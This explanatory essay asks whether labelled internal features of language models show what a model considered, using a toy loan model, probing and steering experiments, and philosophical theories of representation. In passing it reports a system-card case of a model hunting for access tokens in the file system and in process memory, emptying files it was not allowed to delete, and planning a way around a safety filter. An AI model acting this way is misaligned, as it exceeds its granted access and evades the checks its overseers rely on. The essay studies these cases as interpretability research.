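# Do labelled features inside a neural network show what the model considered?

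## From a labelled feature to a claim about what a model considered

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn their abilities from data rather than from rules written by programmers, so researchers look for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity and name them. Some names are concrete, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", while others, such as "strategic manipulation" or "guilt", are words people use to describe motives.

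Names like these make it easy to infer what the model considered. Suppose a bank has a language model decide on loan applications. A researcher finds a pattern in the model's activity, names it "loan risk", and sees that it is strong when the model refuses a certain applicant. The researcher then reports that the model refused her because it weighed the risk of lending to her. But the researcher observed only a pattern of numbers and a refusal, not what the model took into account. Someone who has to justify the refusal to the applicant or a superior needs to know the reason for it, and "the model weighed her risk of default" is the right kind of explanation. If the pattern actually tracked a word on the form, though, that person will have defended the refusal with a reason that played no part in it.

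Developers already reason this way about real systems, with varying caution. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to read them from the memory of a running program. Patterns named for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active as it did this. Anthropic speculated that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals "outweighs its risk assessment". In another episode, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead while a pattern named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing"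 was active. Anthropic described the model as ignoring a restriction in a way it "internally represents as morally wrong". Anthropic was more cautious about a case in which the model planned a way around a safety filter. It interpreted the patterns named for secrecy and policy violation as tracking the fact that the model was circumventing a check, not as a sign that the model thought this was wrong.

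### Features, labels and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined in *VASAE*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a piece for general readers, describes such numbers as encoding "Claude's thoughts". This wording is natural, but it assumes much of what needs to be shown.

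One can picture an activation of 4,096 numbers as an arrow *x* in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is another arrow *d* in the same space, with length one. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as a single unit. It is usually a direction, and its value is then *x · d*, which measures how far *x* extends along *d*.

Researchers also use "feature" for things outside the network. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, gives examples from an influential paper on image models, which describes features as connected by the network's weights but elsewhere mentions "dog related features, including heads". The first use refers to something inside the network, and the second to parts of a dog. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two uses with philosophy's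 distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. If "feature" means only the pattern inside the network, whether a given feature represents anything remains an open question.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. They might collect a thousand loan files, mark each one as risky or safe, and fit a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

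A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation as a sum, *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a direction, and nearly all the amounts *fᵢ* are zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once, regardless of what the directions mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that a network's own neurons are legible enough to study directly, without an SAE. If he is right, researchers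 will still need to attach labels, but to neurons rather than SAE directions.

A label is the word or phrase that a person or another model attaches to a feature, usually after reading the passages on which the feature is most active. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, describes its labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. Sharkey and colleagues argue that all such descriptions are hypotheses until someone tests them, and that the field has often confused hypotheses with conclusions. A newer tool produces a full description instead of a short label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The training does not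 explicitly reward faithfulness, so these descriptions need testing as much as short labels do, however fluent they are.

Steering means adding a direction to, or subtracting it from, a model's activations as it runs and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering rarely has such a clear effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that the same intervention can push outputs in inconsistent directions in different contexts and disrupt behaviour unrelated to the target.

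Ablation removes a feature from the activations, for example by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x · d*)*d*, which sets the feature's value to zero. If the output changes, the feature contributed to it.

### A toy loan model

Let a loan model compute one number, the decision margin, and approve the loan when the margin is above zero:

margin = 1.2 + 0.8*a* − 1.5*r*

Here *a* is the value of an income feature and *r* is the value of a feature labelled "loan risk". An applicant with *a* = 1 and *r* = 1.6 has a margin of 1.2 + 0.8 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the model refuses. Ablating the risk feature sets *r* to 0 and raises the margin to 2.0, so the model approves. Steering *r* to different values shows that, at this income, the decision flips when *r* passes about 1.33.

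Changing *r* reversed the outcome while everything else stayed fixed, which in a model this simple establishes that *r* made the difference. But the formula uses *r* only as a number, regardless of what it stands for. Suppose *r* could come from one of three computations: five times the applicant's probability of default, 0.4 for each missed payment, or 0.8 for each appearance of the word "default" in the file. An applicant with a 32% probability of default, four missed payments and two appearances of the word has *r* = 1.6 on all three, but the results can differ for other applicants. The table gives the margin for three people with the same income, *a* = 1.

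| Applicant's file | *r* from probability of default | *r* from missed payments | *r* from the word "default" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% probability, four missed payments, word appears twice | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2% probability, no missed payments, form twice mentions a "default repayment date" | 1.85 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 32% probability because her employer is closing, no missed payments, word absent | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

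Ablating *r* for the applicant in the top row turns −0.4 into 2.0 in every column, so repeating that experiment cannot show which column describes the model. The other two applicants distinguish the columns, but a researcher has to think of them. Ordinary files seldom include such cases, because people who miss payments tend to be riskier borrowers and their files tend to contain the word.

The word-counting model is plausible. In a June 2026 note on an SAE variant, researchers at Anthropic wrote that many SAE features concern syntax or the specific tokens a model uses to state its decision. A feature for such tokens could be active at every refusal simply because refusals contain the phrase "credit risk".

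A label can also accurately describe the passages that activate a feature but be a poor guide to the feature's effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features in Google's Gemma 2 models a separate score for each. Both scores use the set of words that a feature's direction points towards in the model's vocabulary. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the model's writing. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

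Real networks also lack a fixed coefficient like the toy model's −1.5. Anthropic reran the credentials episode while steering with a feature labelled for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature led the model to pursue its task by ordinary means, while adding a moderate amount led it to stop and refuse. Both changes reduced the search for credentials, so neither a positive nor a negative coefficient on *r* would describe the feature's effect correctly.

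### Causes and considerations

A loan officer refuses an application at six in the evening. The applicant has a bad credit record, and the officer is tired. Suppose she would have approved the application if the record had been clean, and would also have approved it, bad record included, at nine in the morning. Then the record and her tiredness both caused the refusal, in the same sense that *r* caused the toy model's refusal. But only the record was a consideration, meaning something that counted against the loan and that she took into account as counting against it. She did not think her tiredness made the applicant a worse borrower.

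The difference shows when the officer learns more. If she learns that the record belongs to someone else with the same name, she loses her ground for refusing. If she learns how tired she was, she may well distrust her decision and look at the file again, but she has learned nothing about the applicant. Tiredness can also be a consideration, for example when she is deciding whether to drive home or whether to leave the file until morning. Whether a fact is a consideration depends on its role in a particular decision, and a list of the things that made a difference does not show that role.

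A formula can't show what the officer considered either. A statistician with a few hundred of her decisions could fit an equation to them, with one term for the credit record and another for the hours since she last slept. Both terms would lower the margin, and a high enough income would make up for either. The minus sign on risk in the toy model and its trade-off with income therefore don't show that the model counted risk against the loan or weighed it against income, because the term for lost sleep has the same sign and makes the same trade-off.

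### The four steps of the inference

The report that the model weighed the applicant's risk combines four claims.

1. The label fits what the feature responds to: its value is high for risky applicants and low for safe ones, including in cases where risk parts company with missed payments and with the word "default".
2. The feature has that content. It represents risk.
3. The content explains the feature's effect on the decision.
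4. The model weighs the risk: it lets risk move the decision against the loan, by an amount that other considerations can outweigh or cancel.

A label may fit a feature that represents something else, or nothing. A high value of *r* for a safe applicant misrepresents her only if *r* represents risk. If *r* merely correlates with risk, as the thickness of a file might, the high value is an exception to the correlation rather than an error. Williams and colleagues hold that explaining a network by its features means explaining it by representations, which are internal states whose function is to encode something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Calling *r* a risk feature in this sense attributes such a function to it, and theories of content disagree about where that function could come from.

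A state with the right content may also have its effect for an unrelated reason. Suppose a colleague leaves a memo on the officer's desk concluding that the applicant is a poor risk. The memo is so long that it buries her proof of income, and the officer refuses her for lack of that proof. The memo is about risk and it caused the refusal, but a memo of the same length on another subject would have had the same effect. Similarly, when a researcher adds a large multiple of a direction to a network's activations, the size of the addition alone may disrupt the later layers.

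A related doubt applies to features that nobody has intervened on. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses an analysis in which features labelled "Kobe Bryant", "California" and "Capitals" were active while a model completed the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The paper leaves open whether such features are the units in which the model represents the problem or only correlate with particular patterns of activation, even though the active features look very much like reasoning from the player to the state to its capital.

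The difference between the third claim and weighing is the easiest to miss. Suppose the officer reads that the applicant defaulted during a divorce. This reminds her of her own divorce, and she hurries through the rest of the file and overlooks a guarantor who would have changed her mind. What she read about the default explains the refusal, and reading about some other misfortune would not have upset her. Yet she never held the default against the applicant. Similarly, a representation of risk in a model could lead to a refusal through a process in which the relevance of risk to the loan plays no part.

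Anthropic's remark that a desire outweighed a risk assessment in Mythos Preview can be true only if the model had both and weighed them against each other. The card's main evidence is that relevant features were active at the right moments: one related to security risks, which grew stronger during the memory search, and others for persistence and for falling back on another method. That is some evidence that the labels fit. The steering results show that at least one of the risk-related features could affect the search. But the search declined whichever way the researchers pushed that feature, which is hard to reconcile with a simple picture in which the model weighed its estimate of the risk against a desire and the desire won.

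## The view that a feature which tracks a concept and drives behaviour is a consideration

Taking feature labels at face value has a serious argument and some better cases behind it, although Anthropic's steering results for Mythos Preview are awkward for the practice. People attribute considerations to each other on modest evidence. Colleagues will say that a loan officer considered the credit record if she read and understood it, it influenced her decision, and she would have approved the loan had she believed the record was clean. Now take a feature in a network that rises with an applicant's risk of default, and suppose that changing it alters the decision as a changed estimate of the risk would. The feature seems to do for the network what reading the record did for the officer, and it is hard to identify anything missing.

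Asking a model for its reasons may not be better than examining its features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, so the features were a better guide to the computation here than the model's explanation.

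### Harding's three criteria

The view needs a test for whether a feature represents risk or only correlates with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into experiments.

Split a network at some layer. The part below, the encoder, turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and the part above, the decoder, turns *h*(*s*) into an output. The network performs a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Let *Z* be a property of the inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The activations at that layer represent *Z* if they meet three criteria:

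1. Information: the activations carry information about *Z*.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about *Z*.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

A probe tests the first criterion. The information that activations carry about *Z* is I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before the activation is known and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty after. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), so the activations carry at least H(*Z*) minus that loss. If half of all applicants are risky, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about risk.

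For the second criterion, Harding defines an "ablate" intervention, which changes *h*(*s*) so that probes for *Z* become less certain while probes for other properties read the same as before. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the network was using the information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. A switch to 99% "was" might also count as worse performance, but it would not show whether the network was using that information.

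A "correct" intervention tests the third criterion. It moves the probes' readings towards the true answer and again leaves other properties unchanged. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

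Nobody knows exactly how the decoder extracts information from an activation, so the probes serve as a proxy for it. Ideally, an intervention would produce the intended output from every plausible probe for *Z* and leave the outputs of all other probes unchanged. Real experiments can only approximate this, so Harding treats evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

### The criteria applied to the loan model

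In the toy loan model, the activation is the pair (*a*, *r*), the decoder is the formula for the margin, and the task is to approve people who will repay and refuse those who won't. Suppose a probe outputs "risky" when *r* is above 0.8, "safe" when it is below 0.8, and neither when it is exactly 0.8.

An ablate intervention in Harding's sense has to remove the information, leaving the probe's output uncertain, which here means setting *r* to 0.8. Setting *r* to 0 doesn't qualify, because the probe then outputs "safe" with high confidence. With *r* set to 0.8, the applicant with *a* = 1 and an original *r* of 1.6 has a margin of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the model approves a loan it had correctly refused, which is how ablation is expected to worsen its performance.

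One example of the correct intervention involves the safe applicant whose form twice mentions a "default repayment date". In the version of the model that counts the word "default", she has *r* = 1.6 and a margin of −0.4. Moving *r* to 0.1, where the probe reads "safe", raises her margin to 1.85 and gets her the loan. So *r* appears to have misrepresented her risk.

But this is the word-counting version, and it has apparently passed all three tests. The number of times the word appears carries information about risk in ordinary files, the model uses that number, and changing it can repair a mistake. The rule about leaving other properties alone ought to catch the problem. A probe for the word count also reads *r*, so any change to *r* affects that probe as well, and the experiment has not isolated risk. One remedy Harding mentions is to experiment on inputs where risk and the word count differ,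 such as files that use the word innocently. On those files the probe for risk would fail and the probe for the word would succeed. If two properties cannot be separated at all, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

With that rule in force, the criteria, unlike a list of causes, exclude the loan officer's tiredness, because it carries no information about the applicant and cannot be wrong about her. They are less good at excluding the officer's state of mind if reading about a default reminded her of her own divorce. That state represented the default, and without it she would have approved the loan. A researcher would have expected the same result if she had held the default against the applicant.

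Harding also claims less than the face-value view needs. The criteria are for when a component of a system represents something, and Harding expressly sets aside representation by the system as a whole. Part of the loan model could therefore represent risk by these criteria even if the model as a whole had no attitude to risk.

### Swapping Texas for California

In the best-known experiment in favour of the face-value view, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. It could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

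Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, few of them active at once, replace the original model's neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer, removed those with little influence, and grouped by hand those that seemed to play the same role. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Together, these two groups promoted "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

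The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They set the Dallas features to −2 times their usual value. The Texas features weakened, the group of features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model's output shifted to other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).

The researchers then swapped the intermediate step. They ran a similar prompt about the state containing Oakland and identified the features that played the same role as the Texas features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The table shows this swap and four similar ones from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, all made on the Dallas prompt.

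| Place in the second prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength of the addition | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Swapping features gives better evidence than changing their strength. If "Austin" becomes less likely when researchers turn the Texas features down, the features might be about Texas, but they might also just promote the word "Austin", or the intervention might have damaged whatever computes the answer. In a swap, the question stays the same and the new answer follows from a fact about the new place. Anyone who knows the label and some geography can predict "Victoria" without inspecting the network, whereas damage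 alone gives no reason to expect that answer.

The five results vary in strength. Sacramento is the least surprising, since the model already gave it a third of the probability when the researchers only suppressed Dallas. The model is much less likely to produce Constantinople by accident, but the researchers had to set the features to eight times their value to get it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than American states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

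The swap may have carried over a tendency to say "Sacramento", because the California features came from a prompt where the model was about to say that word. However, the researchers put features that promote one particular city's name into a separate group. When they suppressed the group for naming capitals, the model stopped naming capitals, which suggests that the Texas features do not produce "Austin" on their own. A cleaner test would put the California features into a question about a state's largest city. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the features are about California, and "Sacramento" if they only promote that word.

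The equivalent for a bank's language model would be to replace a feature labelled "risk of default" with one labelled "incomplete application". If the labels are right, the model should ask the applicant for the missing documents instead of refusing her.

An experiment on poetry comes closer to showing consideration in the everyday sense. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Without intervention, the model wrote of a hunger "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they added features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. The researchers describe the model as considering several possibilities, and it did have two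 candidates available, each able to shape the line. But this does not show that the model compared their merits, because the stronger feature may determine the rhyme without any such comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The replacement model does not fully reproduce the original, so they make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. They call their labels very rough. One feature in the Texas group, for example, responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question about Dallas. However, they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the results.

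The method also takes as given the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", an important step worked by changing where attention went, so the graph could not show it. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

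These gaps weaken conclusions about what a graph omits more than conclusions about what it includes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety. If the graph of a loan refusal contains a risk feature but no feature for the applicant's nationality, the bank cannot conclude that nationality played no part.

### Representation without settled goals

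The Dallas experiments concern one model and a handful of prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue more broadly that language models meet all the conditions they collect from several philosophical theories of representation, so their conclusion depends less on which theory is right.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the information about the board affected its predictions. When a quarter of the possible openings were left out of training, the model did equally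 well on games that began with them.

Other theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents. For these, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which GPT-3, a text-only model, could work out the numerical colour values of blues from examples that matched shades of red to their values. On reasoning, they cite a network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and later learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle. They also think training is close enough to natural selection to satisfy theories that tie content to function, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

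Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the case for representation in language models is strong, though they acknowledge evidence against it. Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and language models that have learned that A is B can fail to infer that B is A. The conditions also come in degrees, and even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little.

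They reach no such conclusion about beliefs and desires, which they regard as an open question. They argue that nearly every theory of these also requires stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence that models have them is mixed. Agents that write software break a goal into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But the goal comes from a user's prompt, and training, system instructions and the user all influence behaviour without a clear order of priority. They think the most serious difficulty is that small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might amount to a separate agent with its own goals, or the varied behaviour might serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user.

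This gives the face-value view an odd consequence. A risk feature might pass all of Harding's tests when the bank's instruction reads "assess this application" but stop affecting decisions when it reads "process this application". The feature may still represent risk under both instructions. But it would be strange to say that the model cares about risk if changing one verb stops risk from affecting its decisions, just as we would hesitate to call a human lender prudent if the same change made them ignore risk.

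### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat neurons as reasons, not only as representations. Their method begins with a sample of situations, which they call possible worlds. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, each world is an image together with its correct label. A neuron's reasons vector lists its value in each world in the sample. A proposition, such as "the image depicts a 3", is the set of worlds in which it is true.

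To turn the vector into a reason, one starts with a prior probability for each world, multiplies it by *e* raised to the neuron's value there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Worlds in which the neuron is highly active become more probable. The neuron's strength as a reason for a proposition *A* is then

strength = ½ ln (posterior odds of *A* / prior odds of *A*).

Suppose one image in ten is a 3, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a neuron has the value 2.2 on every 3 and 0 on every other image. Since *e*^2.2 is about 9, each 3 now counts nine times as much as before. Together the 3s count as much as all the other images, so the probability of a 3 rises from 10% to 50%. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9, so the strength is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. A negative strength means that the neuron counts against the proposition. Hornischer and Leitgeb's example neuron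 has a strength of 2.36 for "3", which on the same prior would raise the probability to about 93%. They combine several neurons by adding the vectors.

They tested the method on LeNet, a classic image-recognition network, which they trained to over 99% accuracy. In the first experiment, they took images of a given digit and changed the 20 neurons, in a layer of 128, that counted most strongly against that digit. For every digit except 1, this always made the network give a wrong answer. In a harder second experiment, they took images of other digits, changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for a target digit, and recorded a success only if the network gave that digit as its answer. This worked about 60% of the time for target digits other than 3, 4 and 9. After they retrained the network with an additional objective that rewarded strong reasons, success rates were between 60% and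 80% for all ten digits.

They also changed a few neurons in a small language model that was classifying film reviews. This flipped its output from positive to negative in 97.9% of cases and from negative to positive in 98.6%. They present the work as a broad first trial and call for tests on larger models and harder tasks.

The strength of a neuron's evidence for a 3 cannot by itself establish that the neuron supplies the network's own reason for answering "3". The researcher chooses the sample, the labels and the prior probabilities, and could calculate a strength for any number that varies with the image, such as the count of dark pixels in its top left corner. The interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, which the formula does not show.

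The formula also gives a single feature a strength for each of many propositions. Take eight loan files, four of which contain the word "default" twice, and let *r* be 1.6 in those four and 0 in the rest. Three of the four applicants whose files contain the word go on to default, as does one of the other four. The strength of *r* is then about 0.35 for "this applicant will default" and 0.8 for "this file contains the word". If the applicants who defaulted had been exactly those whose files contain the word, the two strengths would have been equal. So a researcher who calculates only the first strength will find that *r* is a reason to expect default, even in the model that counts words.

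The neurons may also be too close to the output to count as considerations. In LeNet, the researchers changed the layer immediately before the output, and in the language model they intervened in the last layer. A neuron there may encode the answer the network has already reached, rather than something that led to it. It would then be excellent evidence of what the network decided, but it would not represent one of the reasons for that decision.

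Even so, the digit case is about as favourable to the face-value view as any could be. The neurons indicate a 3, they make the network more likely to answer "3", and a badly written 8 could presumably activate them by mistake. The evidence and the answer are also about the same thing, so anything that supports the proposition that the image is a 3 also supports the answer "3", and we don't need to explain further why it counts in favour.

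Hornischer and Leitgeb consider only reasons for believing something, not reasons for doing something. That matters little for a network that only classifies images, but it matters for loan decisions, because a lender has to act on its beliefs. A bank that wants its money back counts a likely default against the loan, while a predatory lender that hopes to seize a valuable house counts it in favour. Both could rely on the same feature as an equally strong reason to believe that the applicant will default, and reach opposite decisions.

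## The view that a feature means what it was selected to indicate

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting an activation and seeing whether the output improves. This assumes a standard by which the original activation was wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that probes and interventions cannot supply this standard by themselves. These methods can show that a state carries information and affects the output, but any link in a causal chain may do both, and being such a link does not make a state capable of error.

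Many philosophers think a state's history determines what it represents. On their view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating that thing helped states of its kind persist. Their usual example is a frog.

### Flies, pellets and the possibility of error

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. When one goes by, the frog's visual system produces a signal that triggers the tongue. If someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the same signal occurs and the frog snaps at the pellet. We would naturally say that the frog made a mistake.

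If the frog's signal represented whatever causes it, the signal could never be wrong. Pellets cause it as well as flies, so its content would be "fly or pellet", which is true when a pellet is present. Anything else that fooled the frog would become part of the content in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces this objection to Jerry Fodor, and philosophers follow him in calling it the disjunction problem.

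Defining a signal's meaning by correlation instead of cause also fails to allow for error. If flies cause 90 of every 100 signals and pellets cause the other 10, the signal indicates a fly 90% of the time and "a fly or a pellet" 100% of the time. The best correlate is therefore "a fly or a pellet", and a signal with that meaning is never wrong. A researcher who widens a feature's label until it covers every passage that activates the feature will have the same problem.

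### What history adds

Teleosemantics starts with the frog's ancestors. Some of them had a visual mechanism that produced the signal when something small, dark and moving went by, and a motor mechanism that responded with the tongue. This caught food often enough that these frogs left more offspring than others, and the offspring inherited the mechanisms. Frogs have these mechanisms now because the mechanisms got food for their ancestors.

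Philosophers call such an effect a function, and more specifically an etiological function, because it depends on history. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, the frog's signal is wrong when it occurs without the circumstance that made such signals useful. Triggering the signal does not make pellets part of its content, because swallowing pellets never helped a frog survive.

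The signal also doesn't have to be right most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. A needless glance upwards does little harm, while a missed eagle may kill a monkey. The call still means "eagle", because only real eagles explain why making it benefited the monkeys. Labels based on the passages where a feature is most active could therefore be wrong, because a feature could represent risk even if safe applicants caused most of its activity.

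### What the frog's signal represents

Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first theories of this kind, identifies a signal's content by asking what has to be true for the system that uses the signal to do its job. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system uses it. The prey-catching system's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so because the signal coincided with food. So the content is "there is frog food here now", and the signal is false when a pellet triggers it.

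Millikan also requires a systematic rule that pairs different signals with different circumstances. When a honeybee finds nectar, its dance guides other bees to the place. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suggests that two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Because the rule is general, a dance has content even if it is at an angle no bee has used before.

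Karen Neander looks instead at how the signal arises, and argues that it represents what natural selection shaped the visual system to respond to. A frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. So the content is roughly "something small, dark and moving". The pellet fits that description, so the frog has represented it correctly even though it isn't food. Error is still possible, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

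The light that reaches the frog's eye also causes the signal, so Neander has to explain why the signal isn't about the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show a further difference between the two theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the brain state represents a place free of snorf, and on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is absurd, because the kimu would run towards a red flag even in a crowd of snorf.

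Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. This assumes that we should choose the content that makes the behaviour most reasonable. Applying that assumption to a neural network is risky because it would let a researcher label a feature with the best available reason for a decision and then cite the label as evidence that the model had that reason.

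Shea's theory, which he calls varitel semantics, starts from correlation. A state carries information about a condition if P(condition | state) ≠ P(condition), so that knowing the state changes the odds. Every state carries information about many conditions in this sense, so Shea selects the correlations that explain how the system succeeds at its task. A task is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In addition, either someone must have designed the system to produce that outcome, or something must have stabilised it, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or its contribution to an organism's survival.

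He illustrates this with a small machine that moves along a workbench to a charging point. One of its internal states correlates with its position. If light falls from one side, the same state also correlates with brightness. But the correlation with brightness explains how the machine reaches the charger only when we add that brightness varies with position, so the state represents position. The same reasoning favours the view that the frog's signal represents food, because the signal's correlation with small, dark, moving things explains how the frog feeds itself only when we add that many such things are edible.

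### Fly, food or small dark thing

These theorists can agree on everything a biologist could observe about the frog and still assign its signal different contents. Critics conclude that functions do not determine content. Fodor imagines that all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small, dark, moving things, and that all the small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so a history of selection fits both descriptions of what the signal is for.

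The difficulty remains even if some small, dark things are not flies, because selection acts on whole chains of effects. The frog's mechanism responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them. Catching them nourished the frog, and that helped it reproduce. Each step helps explain why the mechanism persisted.

Fred Dretske gave a similar example of marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them upwards to their death. In that case, the magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

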